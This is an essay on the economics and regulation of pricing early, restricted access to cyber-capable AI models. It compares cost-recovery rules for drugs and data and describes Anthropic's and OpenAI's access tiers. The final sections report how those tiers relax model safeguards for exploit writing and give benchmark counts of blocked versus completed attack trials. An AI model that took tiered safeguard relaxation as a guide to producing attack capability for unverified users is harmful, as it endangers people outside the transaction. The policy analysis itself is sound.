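The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* gives the same totals for revenue and computing. Revenue grew 14-fold in a year, while the cost of serving customers little more than doubled. That cost therefore fell from 88 cents of every dollar of revenue, which was nothing like a software business, to 15 cents. This is much closer to software, though still far more than a download costs.

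The $2.38 billion covers the computing that runs Claude for paying customers. It excludes free use, which Tom's Hardware estimates took at most $640 million of computing in the half-year, and training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, which took at least $5.93 billion. It also excludes marketing and the cut that cloud companies take when they resell Claude, which together took another 19 cents of each dollar. Some of that belongs in the marginal cost of early access, because Anthropic may pay a fee on every sale to an approved user who comes through a cloud company.

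### Why 15 cents is not the cost of a restricted model

Taking 15% of a restricted model's list price does not give its marginal cost. The 15% is a ratio of cost to revenue, so it depends on prices as much as on computing costs. For Mythos Preview, priced at $125 per million output tokens, this method gives $18.75. If Anthropic had halved the price, the estimate would also have halved, even though the model would have needed the same amount of computing.

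The ratio also averages over very different products. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a private-company research firm, lists Sonnet 5.5 at $10 per million tokens written, Opus 5.5 at $20 and Fable 5.1 at $50. Monthly subscriptions brought in 21% of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Serving a subscriber can cost anywhere from almost nothing to a large part of the monthly fee, depending on how much they use the service. A restricted model is usually among the largest and most expensive to run, so its cost per token probably exceeds the company's average. Its cost per dollar of revenue could be higher or lower than average, depending on how far Anthropic sets the price above cost.

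Comparing the two half-years seems to give a figure closer to the marginal cost. Revenue rose by $15.13 billion and serving costs by $1.36 billion, or about 9 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. But Anthropic changed its models, prices and server efficiency over that year, so the 9 cents combines the cost of serving additional customers with savings on existing ones.

Another problem with treating any of these numbers as marginal costs is that Anthropic books most of its computing 12 to 18 months ahead and records the expense when the capacity becomes available, whether or not customers use it. It told investors that this computing base did not vary with demand during the period. Much of the $2.38 billion was therefore fixed in the short run, and turning away one defender would have saved almost none of it. Anthropic also uses one pool of processors for training, research and customers,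 and does not disclose how it decides the split.

The prospectus shows that Anthropic's prices, taken together, cover much more than the cost of serving customers. It does not give the cost of one more scan by Mythos, which depends mostly on how busy the processors are.

### When computing power is scarce

When the servers are full, a defender's scan takes the place of other work. The efficient price then has two parts:

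p = c + d

Here c is the cost the scan adds, and d is the value of the use it displaces, minus what that use would have cost to serve. Suppose a scan adds $100 of cost and takes processors from another customer, who would have got $900 of value from work that also cost $100 to serve. Then d is $800 and the price should be $900. At that price, a defender who expects $1,000 of benefit from the scan should go ahead, and one who expects $600 should wait. When the servers have room, d is zero, so the price falls to $100 and both should go ahead.

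This is Hotelling's rent for a full train, and in 2026 AI computing capacity was usually full. Anthropic's filing, quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, describes customer demand as consistently exceeding the available computing. In April, the month Project Glasswing began, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. Fortune (2026) described the same shortage across the industry, with processors getting more expensive and companies having to choose which products to favour. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* says that software companies could grow 10-fold or 100-fold at short notice, but that there would not be enough computing if AI had 100 times more users tomorrow.

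The list price does not show how large d is. The same expert observes that AI companies currently prefer to limit each customer's use rather than raise prices. Customers who reach a limit may have been willing to pay more than the list price, so the displaced work could be worth more than that. It could also be worth very little, because the developer chooses what to displace. If it makes room for a hospital's scan by slowing some free conversations, d may be only a few dollars.

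A high d also doesn't mean that every defender should pay it. Scarcity makes it more expensive to help a defender whose repairs protect other people, but it doesn't determine who should pay.

Running work when the servers are quiet can lower the cost. Anthropic charges less for batch processing because the customer agrees to wait for the answer. Most scans of existing code can wait, so a volunteer who maintains open-source software could run them when d is close to zero. A team responding to an attack can't wait, and it makes sense to charge more for urgent work, whoever pays.

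### Renting more computing at short notice

A developer whose servers are full can either turn work away or rent extra processors, so the cost of one more scan is the cheaper of the two. Anthropic's amended filing of November 2 gives some idea of how expensive renting is. The company used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter, and described it as costing "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Sacra puts all computing and infrastructure for the quarter at $9.86 billion, so short-term capacity made up about half.

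The result was an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The loss includes a $2.0 billion accounting charge for a programme that matches donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the headline loss overstates the effect of computing. Still, revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 to $1.72. Sacra notes that this ratio includes training and research, so it doesn't measure the profit on serving customers. Anthropic expects to use more short-term computing in the near term.

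When computing is scarce, a price equal to marginal cost can pay for some of the fixed cost without any tax or extra fee. Hotelling's bridge loses money at such a price because an extra crossing costs less than the average one, but an extra computing job can cost more than the average one. Suppose a developer has long-term access to processors for 100 jobs at $1 each and has to rent more for another 20 jobs at $3 each. Serving all 120 jobs costs $160, or about $1.33 a job on average, but the marginal cost is $3. If every customer pays $3 a job, the developer collects $360 and has $200 left over for training.

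This could reverse quickly. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of computing and infrastructure, mostly over the next two decades, and owes Google and Amazon minimum payments even if it leaves the capacity unused. It warns investors that its margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue to support it. If that happens, many processors will sit idle at times, and one more scan will cost little beyond what Anthropic already owes. The software argument would then apply quite well to early access for as long as the spare capacity lasted, and a price set during a shortage should not stay in place after the shortage ends.

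### Vetting and monitoring

Unlike a company selling ordinary software, the developer of a restricted model has to check every applicant, and a check costs about the same for a small user as for a large one. Suppose a review takes five hours of staff time at $100 an hour, or $500. That adds 0.5% to the bill of a bank buying $100,000 of scanning, but 250% to the bill of a volunteer who needs $200 of tokens.

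Rejected applicants also raise the cost of vetting. If the developer approves half of those who apply, each approved user accounts for two reviews, or $1,000. Charging everyone an application fee would spread this cost more evenly and discourage frivolous applications, but the volunteer would have to risk $500 on being accepted. If the developer recovers the cost through the price per token instead, the bank pays for most of the vetting and the volunteer for very little. Large customers then pay slightly more than their own marginal cost, which seems a small distortion if it keeps the volunteer in the programme.

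Reviewers' time, like processors, can run short. Heavy demand has already slowed some of Anthropic's approvals, so each new applicant makes others wait. Hiring more reviewers is easier than building a data centre, but they must be able to tell a security firm from a front for criminals.

The cost of monitoring, unlike that of vetting, grows with use. Defenders are likely to set off more alarms than other customers because their ordinary work looks like an attack. Monitoring an approved user may therefore cost more per token than monitoring a member of the public, even on the same underlying model. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes what it spends on this. A charge for vetting and monitoring is easy to justify in principle, but outsiders cannot yet judge how large it should be.

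### Models that last for months

Leading AI models earn most of their money within months, whereas a bridge can serve travellers for a century and a software company can sell a program for years. OnlyCFO, a newsletter about company finance, points to Anthropic's filing, in which models released in the six months to the end of September accounted for over 80% of third-quarter revenue. Restricted models are replaced just as quickly. Mythos 5 followed Mythos Preview after nine weeks, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* dates Mythos 5.1 to September 1.

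A model with a short life has a small q in the break-even formula. If a model costs $60 million to develop and customers use a million units a month, the fixed cost is $1 a unit over five years but $10 a unit over six months.

OnlyCFO calculates that if half of Anthropic's research and development counted as a cost of serving customers, the company would have kept about 55 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, rather than 85. The newsletter calls the choice of half arbitrary, and the calculation doesn't measure the cost of serving one more user. Even if Anthropic has to keep doing research, that research is not a marginal cost, because one more hospital using Mythos adds nothing to the cost of training the next model.

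The short life does weaken Hotelling's argument in another way. The money for an existing bridge has already been spent, whether or not anyone pays a toll. Most of a developer's fixed costs are still to come, for models it may or may not train, and it will want someone to pay for them. That is a reason to charge customers as a whole more than marginal cost, but it doesn't require charging vetted defenders more, since they are a small part of the business. Even the $100 million of free use that Anthropic promised in April, valued at list price, equals about 0.6% of its revenue for the first half of the year.

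### Why falling costs do not make the newest model cheap

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has found that the lowest price at which any model offers a given level of performance falls very rapidly from year to year. Early access, however, involves new abilities that only one or two models have. Developers use part of each efficiency gain to build larger models that work on a problem for longer, so the best model available can stay expensive while last year's abilities become much cheaper. Mythos Preview's list price was five times that of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading public model at the time.

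New versions can also be cheaper to use than the ones they replace. Anthropic says, according to Tom's Hardware, that typical work costs about 25% less with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5, and that each task costs about 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. Lower prices and better efficiency both contributed. Sacra says price cuts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, so customers received some of the savings.

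Poor defenders may not be able to wait for prices to fall. Even if prices for security work fell tenfold a year, the water utility that can spend $500 on a task priced at $1,250 could not afford it for almost five months. Mythos Preview's head start lasted about eleven weeks, so the utility would begin its repairs too late, and attackers would benefit from the lower prices too.

### Hosted models and downloadable weights

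All of this assumes that the developer hosts the model on servers it owns or rents. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds, so anyone can download and run it. According to Sacra, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 this way, with 2.8 trillion weights. If each weight takes one byte, the file is 2.8 terabytes. Sending it would cost $140 at an assumed five cents a gigabyte, which is trivial for an organisation that plans to use the model heavily.

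The software argument applies very well to the model's weights. One more download takes no processors away from Moonshot's other users, and a fee for the weights would exclude people whom Moonshot could supply at almost no cost. But the model is far too large to run on a single processor, so most small defenders would have to pay somebody to host it.

They would have a choice of hosts, however, because American companies such as Fireworks offer Kimi K3 on their own servers. A host that did not train the model has no training cost to recover, so its F is much smaller. Competition among hosts then pushes the price toward the cost of running the model, and customers get something close to Hotelling's price without a government subsidy. Moonshot still has to pay for the training in some other way, so Hotelling's question about the fixed cost remains.

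Publishing a dangerous model's weights keeps the price of access low, but the developer then cannot vet the people who download them, watch what they do or reliably stop them from removing the safeguards. Some hosts of Kimi K3 promise to keep no customer data. Many businesses want this, but it leaves investigators little to examine after an attack. Sending the weights only to approved defenders would be safer than publishing them, and the developer would still not have to run the model on its own processors. However, a thief who copied the file from one careless customer could pass it to anyone.

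A hosted model costs more to serve partly because the developer keeps the ability to shut it down. Anthropic was able to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June because it controlled access to them. Both models would have kept running if customers had held the weights.

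## Limiting the charge to cost

A developer that hosts a restricted model decides who may use it and what they pay, and an approved defender may have no comparable alternative. A cost-recovery rule, which allows a charge to cover only stated costs, would limit how much the developer could profit from that position. American regulators have applied such rules to unapproved drugs and medical devices for decades, and the European Union now limits some charges for data in the same way.

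How much a seller can charge depends on which costs the rule allows. A direct-cost rule allows only the cost of supplying the product, such as a drug's ingredients and shipping, or the processor time a model uses. Some rules also allow administrative costs, which for a restricted model would mean vetting and monitoring. A full-cost rule also lets the seller recover what it spent developing the product.

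### How the American drug rule works

Drug companies in the United States normally need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a drug, but patients can get it earlier in two ways. In a clinical trial, researchers give the drug to volunteers to test whether it is safe and effective. Under expanded access, people with serious diseases and no good alternative receive it as treatment. Early access to a restricted model is more like expanded access, which exists mainly to help the patient rather than to test the drug.

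Only the sponsor, the company or sometimes the doctor responsible for the trial or programme, may ask to charge, and it needs written permission before it bills anyone. A company that wants to charge for its own drug in a trial must show that the drug could be significantly better than existing products, that the trial is essential for approval or for a major change to the label, and that the drug's cost is so extraordinary for the company that the trial could not go ahead without charging. FDA's *Charging for Investigational Drugs Under an IND* (2024) notes that a cost may be extraordinary for a start-up but not for a large company.

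Charging for expanded access is easier. The sponsor must give reasonable assurance that charging will not delay the drug's development. For the largest programmes, that assurance must include evidence that enough people have enrolled in the trials, since patients who can buy a drug have less reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo.

The rule (FDA, 2012) limits the charge to direct costs, which are those the sponsor can attribute "specifically and exclusively" to supplying the drug for the permitted use. They include raw materials, labour, non-reusable supplies, shipping and storage, as well as the purchase price if the sponsor buys the drug from another manufacturer. They exclude research and development, and any factory the sponsor built mainly for later commercial sales, because the sponsor would have had those expenses even without the trial or expanded access programme.

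When a programme treats a group of patients, the sponsor may also recover its administrative costs, including monitoring and reporting to the agency. The sponsor may not add these costs when the programme treats only one patient, because the agency considers them minor in that case. An independent certified public accountant must approve the calculation. Permission to charge for expanded access lasts for a year at most, and the sponsor can then apply to renew it.

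Later FDA guidance covers programmes that cost more in their first year. Suppose a programme costs $1 million to set up and treats 100 new patients a year for four years. Charging the first year's patients the full set-up cost would add $10,000 to each bill. The sponsor may instead spread the cost over all 400 patients, which adds $2,500 to each bill. It may also pass on the fees of an outside firm that runs the programme, including that firm's profit.

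### Why the drug rule leaves out development

Under the agency's looser 1987 rule, sponsors could recover the costs of manufacture, research, development and handling. According to FDA's *Charging for Investigational Drugs Under an Investigational New Drug Application* (2009), which introduced the present rule, some sponsors took this to cover far more than the cost of supplying the drug. Calculating the costs was also perhaps the slowest part of preparing and reviewing a request.

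The agency objected to letting companies recover development costs mainly because this would let them start selling a drug commercially before approval. It also doubted that the money would matter, because developing a drug is very expensive and a trial has few patients compared with the market for an approved drug. Companies could earn the money back after approval. The agency excluded factory overheads because the share that belonged to a trial or an expanded access programme would usually be tiny, and checking it would require the agency to hire financial experts.

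Small companies objected to the change. A biotechnology firm, a venture capital firm and a state health agency warned that it would make expensive treatments harder to develop. In reply, FDA pointed to the support available for rare-disease drugs, including tax credits, seven years of exclusive sales and grants of up to $350,000 a year for four years. The agency thus treated the reward for development separately from what patients were charged.

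Two commenters suggested a "reasonable administrative fee" instead, which the sponsor could set after consulting patient groups or looking at the price of similar treatments. The agency refused because it would have had no firm basis for telling a fair fee from a commercial price. A rule requiring AI developers to charge a "reasonable" price for early access would have the same problem.

Few sponsors have used the right to charge. From 1997 to 2005, FDA received an average of 22.6 requests to charge per year, about 1.1% of all applications to use investigational drugs. Sponsors asked to charge in about a quarter of the large treatment programmes but in fewer than 1% of single-patient cases. FDA expected the 2009 rule to affect at most 770 more patients a year and did not quantify the benefits. The rule's history is fairly good evidence that a regulator can administer a cost limit, at least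 for a few dozen requests a year, but weak evidence that such a limit widens access.

### Medical devices and shared data

The rule for unapproved medical devices still has the older wording. In its guide *IDE Responsibilities*, FDA tells companies that test devices not to charge more than they need to recover the costs of "manufacture, research, development, and handling". The legal text, 21 CFR 812.7(b), lists the same four costs in the version that FindLaw dates to January 2025. On its face, the rule therefore lets a device company recover research and development costs from the people who take part in its study. FDA also says in an information sheet that the company must justify the proposed charge in its application.

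The wording leaves open how much of the development cost each participant should pay. Suppose a company spends $20 million developing a device, tests it on 200 people and expects to sell 100,000 later. It could recover its development costs, and no more, by charging each participant an extra $100,000 or by charging everyone who ever receives the device an extra $200 or so.

The European Union's 2023 Data Act covers data from connected products such as cars. If an owner asks, the company that holds the data must share it with another business, such as an independent repairer. The company may request reasonable compensation from that business, including a margin that takes account of its own investment in collecting the data. Article 9(4) sets a stricter limit for small and medium-sized firms and non-profit research organisations. They pay no more than the cost of making the data available,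 which includes formatting, transmission and storage but not collecting or producing the data. A firm loses this protection if it has a partner or linked company that is too large to qualify.

In February, the European Commission published a notice, *Data Act* (2026), inviting comments on its draft *Guidelines on the calculation of reasonable compensation* (2026). The draft counts the work of checking a recipient's identity and opening an account as a cost of making data available. It does not let the data holder pass on general overheads or money it has already spent. Small firms and non-profit researchers pay for their own administration but nothing towards building the systems through which the data flows.

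None of these rules limits the price of access to a model such as Mythos. A cap on AI prices might also be less effective than the Data Act's limit, because a developer that dislikes the cap can stop offering early access, while a carmaker must still hand over the data. The agency cannot force drug companies to provide expanded access either. A cap on AI prices would therefore have to leave developers willing to take part.

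### Four prices for the same model

In a hypothetical example, vetted defenders use 1 trillion tokens of a restricted model before its general release. Serving the defenders costs $5 million, and vetting and monitoring them costs $10 million. Developing the model cost $1 billion. One trillion is a million times a million, so every $1 million of cost adds $1 to the price per million tokens.

| What the charge covers | Cost assigned to early users | Price per million tokens |
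|---|---|---|
| Direct cost | $5 million | $5 |
| Direct cost and administration | $15 million | $15 |
| Full cost, with all development charged to early users | $1.015 billion | $1,015 |
| Full cost, with development shared with 100 trillion later tokens | $24.9 million | $24.90 |

In the last row, $1 billion divided among 101 trillion tokens comes to $9.90 per million, which the developer adds to the $15.

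The small water utility from the earlier example needs 10 million tokens and can spend $500. Under the four versions of the charge it would pay $50, $150, $10,150 or $249, so it could afford all but the third, which charges all development to early users. That price would probably also fail to recover the development cost, because it would drive users away. If use fell by nine-tenths, the charge for development alone would have to rise to $10,000 per million tokens.

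An accountant could approve both full-cost prices, because the arithmetic is correct in each. Development costs the same whether early users, later customers or both use the model, so no single way of dividing that cost between them is correct. Somebody has to choose a method, and the choice largely determines the price. Dividing the cost by tokens gives $24.90. Dividing it by time gives about $182 if early access takes up two of the 12 months that the model is on sale. Dividing it by customer gives $15.20 if the early users are 200 organisations out of a million customers.

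Sharing costs by tokens also requires a forecast of later use. The early price should be about $106 if later customers use only 10 trillion tokens, but about $16 if they use 1,000 trillion. A developer that wants to charge early users more can therefore predict low sales. The European Commission's draft recommends estimating future users cautiously and adjusting later charges if the money comes in sooner than expected, but warns that these adjustments can leave the first users paying more than later ones. This is worse in early access because the first users are the defenders the programme exists to help. Giving early users a refund once actual use is known would be fairer.

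The drug rule avoids the forecast by excluding costs the sponsor would have had anyway. The developer of a model like Mythos 5, which is also sold to the public in a safer version, would have paid for the training without any early access, so the limit is $15 per million tokens. The limit is harder to set for a separately trained security model. Suppose the extra training costs $20 million and only approved defenders use the result. The developer would not have spent that money without them, so the same reasoning would allow $35 per million tokens. If the developer later uses the work in a public model, the cost again has to be allocated between the defenders and the public customers.

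Administrative costs require a similar choice. Suppose $8 million of the $10 million pays for building the vetting and monitoring system, and $2 million pays for running it for a year. If the system lasts four years and is used equally each year, spreading the setup cost lowers the first-year price from $15 to $9. Under the European rule, a small defender would pay about $7, with nothing going towards setup. The setup cost should be spread over the life of the vetting system rather than the life of the model, because a developer can keep using the system after replacing the model.

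### Which computing costs should count

The drug rule's definition of a direct cost suits AI poorly. A drug company uses up its ingredients, whereas a developer answers requests with processors that last for years. The rule does not let a sponsor recover the cost of reusable equipment or its depreciation (the value it loses as it ages). This exclusion matters little for a drug if equipment is a tiny share of the cost, as the agency assumed, but processors may account for most of the cost of serving a model.

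Suppose $4 million of the $5 million serving cost is depreciation on processors and the rest is electricity and other running costs. A developer that owned its processors could charge only $1 per million tokens. A developer that paid a cloud company $5 million to run the model might be able to charge $5, just as a drug sponsor can recover the price of a drug it buys from another manufacturer. The rule would then favor renting processors, even where owning them was cheaper. A cap for AI should count processor time at a stated rate, whoever owns the processors.

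A cap that counted only the cost of copying might suit downloadable weights, but for a hosted model it would be close to zero. If lawmakers borrowed the European distinction between producing data and making it available, they would have to decide whether generating a model's answer counts as production. If it did, the developer could charge for sending the text but not for the computing that generated it, and would lose money on almost every request.

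If a cap excludes costs the developer would have had without the defenders, the result depends on the period considered. Anthropic books its computing so far ahead that, in any given week, it would have paid for most of its processors anyway. Over two years, a developer that expected no defenders could book less capacity. A cap should use the longer period, because the shorter one treats defenders' computing as free even when they are using processors that other customers want.

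### What a cap could achieve

The moral argument for capping the charge at cost is that nobody should profit from selling a product before anyone has shown that it is safe. A drug sold that early may also not work, and the buyer may be desperate. The worry about paying for something useless is weaker for Mythos Preview, because it had already found thousands of flaws when Anthropic offered it to defenders.

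The argument from danger is better. By restricting a model, a developer makes access scarce, and approved users may then be willing to pay more for it. The restriction may be entirely justified, but the developer shouldn't earn extra because of it. A developer that makes no profit on restricted access is also easier to believe when it calls a model dangerous, which matters after some people dismissed Project Glasswing as publicity. (A later section considers whether such profits could also affect release dates.)

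The other argument is that lower prices let more defenders in. This is true only if the cap is below what the developer would otherwise charge and price is what keeps defenders out. The drug rule is little evidence either way, because drug sponsors need permission to charge anything at all, whereas AI developers already charge a list price that a cap would have to bring down. FDA allows charging so that companies that could not afford to supply a drug free will supply it at cost. When it explained the rule in 2009, it said it hoped that sponsors with enough money would go on giving drugs away. It accepted that charging could be unfair to poorer patients but said that it could not require free supply.

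A cap is also a poorly targeted way to help small defenders, because large companies get the lower price too. Suppose the developer would charge $50 per million tokens without a cap and $15 with one. On 1 trillion tokens, customers would save $35 million. If large companies use 90% of the tokens, they would get $31.5 million of the savings, which they hardly need. Limiting the cap to small firms and non-profit organisations, as in the Data Act, would help the same small defenders and cost the developer only $3.5 million. The European Union left large companies out of its stricter limit because it considers them able to negotiate. They may be less able to do so when only one or two developers offer a comparable model, but they can at least afford the list price while they look for an alternative.

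Even a good cap does not make access free. A volunteer with no budget cannot pay $15 per million tokens any more than $50.

### Padded costs and slow checks

A seller that may recover its costs has a reason to find more costs to charge for. The old drug rule showed this, and requiring an accountant's approval only partly solves the problem. The accountant can confirm that a developer employed 50 reviewers and added up their pay correctly, but may not know whether 30 would have been enough. The European Commission's draft does not require data holders to use the cheapest method, though it warns that some may rely on slow manual work to increase the charge.

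Developers could also get around a cost limit through payments to related companies. A drug sponsor may pass on an outside administrator's profit, so under a similar rule a developer could overpay an affiliate to do the vetting and include the affiliate's profit in its charge. FDA's guidance recommends telling patients about any relationship between the sponsor and the administrator. An AI rule could go further and exclude affiliates' profits from the charge.

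Customers could help check the costs if they could see them. The drug agency keeps sponsors' figures confidential and does not let patients take part in a dispute over a charge without the sponsor's consent. Under the Data Act, the paying business has a right to enough detail to check the calculation and can take a dispute to a certified body, which must decide within 90 days. The Data Act's rules would suit early access fairly well, since many of the customers are companies with their own accountants. But some of them, such as Google, compete with the developer. The European Commission's draft suggests that when the customer is a rival, only a small group of staff with no commercial role should see the figures.

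All of these procedures are slow by the standards of AI. The head start from Mythos Preview lasted about 11 weeks, so a 90-day dispute would outlast it. The drug agency tries to answer requests to charge within 30 days, which would use up more than a third of that head start. An annual review could come after the developer had replaced the model.

It would be better to let the developer start charging at once and refund any excess after an audit. The 1987 drug rule similarly let sponsors of large treatment programmes begin charging 30 days after notifying FDA, unless the agency objected. FDA ended this in 2009 because it wanted to check the amount before any patient paid. A bank can wait for a refund much more easily than a dying patient, although a small charity might need protection from a high first bill.

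### Weak reasons to economise

If the cap always equals the developer's cost, the developer has no reason to look for savings. Suppose it finds a way to serve the model for $3 per million tokens instead of $5. The cap falls from $15 to $13, and customers get the whole saving.

The problem is probably small for computing. Developers run restricted and public models on mostly the same processors, and they already have a strong reason to cut the cost of serving ordinary customers. The problem is probably larger for vetting and monitoring, because developers do much of this work only for approved users.

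One remedy is to fix the cap for six months or a year and let the developer keep whatever it saves in the meantime. For a restricted model, this could be dangerous. Under a cap of $15 per million tokens, a developer that saves $4 by making its processors more efficient gains no more than one that cuts its monitoring spending from $10 to $6. Customers might not notice the cut, and the people the monitoring protects are not the ones paying. It would be safer to fix only the computing part of the charge and let the developer recover its audited spending on vetting and monitoring.

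### No reward for safe access

A strict cap also means that the developer earns nothing for preparing safe access, and it may end up worse off by taking part when its servers are full. Suppose ordinary customers pay $50 per million tokens and cost $5 to serve, which leaves $45 towards training and profit. Defenders pay $15, which only covers the cost of serving, vetting and monitoring them. If 1 trillion tokens of defensive work displace the same amount of ordinary work, the developer gives up $45 million. It gives up nothing if the processors would otherwise have been idle.

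Two commenters on the proposed drug rule similarly said that charging only for direct costs might not widen access, because companies would have too little financial reason to offer it. FDA replied that recovering both direct and administrative costs gave companies a reasonable incentive because it removed a financial obstacle. That is enough for a company that already wants to help, but it gives other companies little reason to do so. Drug companies can at least look forward to sales after approval, a prospect that the developer of a model that stays restricted doesn't have.

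A cap could include a margin, as the Data Act allows for larger recipients. But if the margin is a percentage of cost, the developer earns more by inflating its costs. At 10%, a developer with costs of $15 million earns $1.5 million, and it can earn $2 million by letting its costs rise to $20 million. A fixed margin of $1.50 per million tokens would also earn $1.5 million on a trillion tokens, but it wouldn't grow with the developer's costs. It would grow with use, which is fine as long as the developer doesn't relax its vetting to attract more.

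How much this matters depends on what else the developer gains. Anthropic's promise of free use in April suggests that it had reasons other than immediate revenue, perhaps including its reputation and the hope of later sales. Such reasons could sustain a modest programme under a strict cap, but they may not be enough for one that takes up a large part of the developer's processors during a shortage.

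### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Patients bear most of the risk of an unapproved drug themselves. When commenters objected to charging people for drugs that might not work and might harm them, FDA replied that informed consent could address this, provided that patients knew the costs, risks and possible benefits. Some drugs also endanger other people, such as antibiotics, whose overuse breeds resistant infections that can spread. But in general, the person who pays for the drug, or whose insurer pays, has agreed to take the risk.

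Outsiders bear most of the risk from a restricted model. If an intruder steals a bank's login and uses the model to attack a hospital, the patients may be harmed, though they consented to nothing and may never have heard of the model. This can happen even when the bank's agreement with the developer is fair to both sides. Unlike a limit on drug charges, which protects the person in danger from exploitation, a limit on AI charges protects only the customer.

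The direct-cost rule is a poor choice for restricted models. It would save customers $10 per million tokens in the example, but the developer would have to pay for vetting and monitoring itself, which would give it a reason to do less of both. The drug rule's treatment of single patients is also unsuitable here. Administration may be a minor cost when a company supplies one patient, but vetting a volunteer can cost more than the tokens the volunteer uses. Direct cost plus administration is the better limit because it lets the developer recover the cost of protecting outsiders without charging defenders for training it would have done anyway.

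Limiting the charge to cost makes access expensive when a model has very few users. If only 100 billion tokens of use shared the same $10 million of vetting and monitoring, the price would rise from $15 to $105 per million tokens. The drug agency accepted higher charges for small groups as unavoidable. In AI, the most dangerous models will tend to have the fewest users and the strictest checks, so a separate cap for each model would make those models the most expensive. Pooling vetting and monitoring costs across all of a developer's restricted models would avoid this, and large customers would pay most of the pooled cost because they use the most tokens.

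The drug limit also ends once the agency approves the drug, when the company can set a commercial price. A restricted model may never receive a comparable approval, so an AI rule would need another endpoint. The cap could sensibly end when a rival puts a model with similar abilities on general sale, since defenders can then switch if the price is too high. But the cap should stay if the rival's safeguards block the requests that defenders need to make.

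## Access tiers and the prices charged for them

No price cap applies to restricted AI models, so their developers decide what to charge. They decide separately what each approved user may do. A permission tier determines which requests the model will answer, and a price tier determines what users pay for the answers. For example, a developer could charge a hospital and a security-testing firm the same price but give them different permissions. Anthropic's tiers differ in permissions but hardly at all in price, while OpenAI charges more for the models in its upper tier.

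### Anthropic's three levels

In October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with an older programme that relaxed the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. The merged programme has three levels, all with access to the same models, which at launch included Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
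|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Testing firms and in-house teams whose main job is to attack systems with permission | Teams authorised to test critical systems, such as power grids and flight software |
| Work unlocked | Investigating intrusions, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Break-in tests on critical infrastructure and research on the most severe techniques |
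| Security required | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced every seven days | Also phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | Also single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

Some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, are forbidden at every level. Running a power grid doesn't qualify a company for Specialized Access, because the Defense level covers most of its security work.

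Anthropic described the earlier version of the programme as free, and its October rules list no charge for approval, but qualifying can still be expensive. An established testing firm needs only one recognised credential for Red Team Access, such as an industry accreditation. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates and recent evidence of client work. From December 15, even Defense users must use phishing-resistant login and stop using long-lived access keys. A small charity may have to pay someone to set this up, although a bank probably has it in place already.

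Individuals, however skilled, cannot apply for tiers above Defense. Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already used, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*. Apple and JPMorganChase therefore kept the advantage they gained when they were chosen for Glasswing in April.

### What each level changes

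Anthropic tested the levels with CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model has to plan and carry out an attack in several stages. Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each challenge under each set of safeguards, or 50 trials per level. As Help Net Security reported, the results were:

| Level | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50, all at the first request | 0 |
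| Defense Access | 46, at some point in the trial | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

For Specialized Access, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives the model's success rate with no safeguards, which is 67.6%. The rate under Red Team Access is 68%, so the highest tier has no advantage over the middle one on this test. The extra permissions in Specialized Access matter for work such as testing a power grid, which the results do not report separately.

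The benchmark consists of attacks, which Defense Access users have no permission to carry out, so the safeguards mostly did what Anthropic intended when they blocked 46 trials. Those blocks don't show that Defense Access is nearly useless. A defender choosing a level would learn more from a test of malware analysis or flaw confirmation. Ten challenges is a small sample, but the gap between 4 and 34 is too wide to attribute to chance.

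The same model produced all these results, and Anthropic charges the same price per token at each access level. Approval alone raised the number of completed attacks from zero to 34.

### OpenAI's Blue and Red

OpenAI's Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on some general models for defensive work, and both individuals and organisations can apply. Only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, which adds models trained specifically for security and allows users to write exploits and run authorised penetration tests.

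An individual needs a paid plan and a physical security key to join Blue. OpenAI also turns off password login and ordinary email recovery, so someone who loses every key may lose the account. Red has stronger verification and its own access controls. Organisations approved for GPT-6 Cyber can connect to it through the API only from approved network addresses.

Blue unlocks less than its description suggests, because only Red relaxes the ordinary safeguards on the newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI found that Blue raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate only from 1.5% to 2.0% on the test of advanced requests described earlier. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an older security model in Red, completed 57.3% of the requests, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%.

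Comparisons between the tiers can also confuse what a model can do with what it is allowed to do. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks on one benchmark, while GPT-6 Astra with Blue refused them all. Astra keeps its ordinary safeguards under Blue, so the refusals don't measure its skill. GPT-6 Cyber led by much less on a separate test of finding weaknesses in websites, scoring 40.3% to Astra's 32%.

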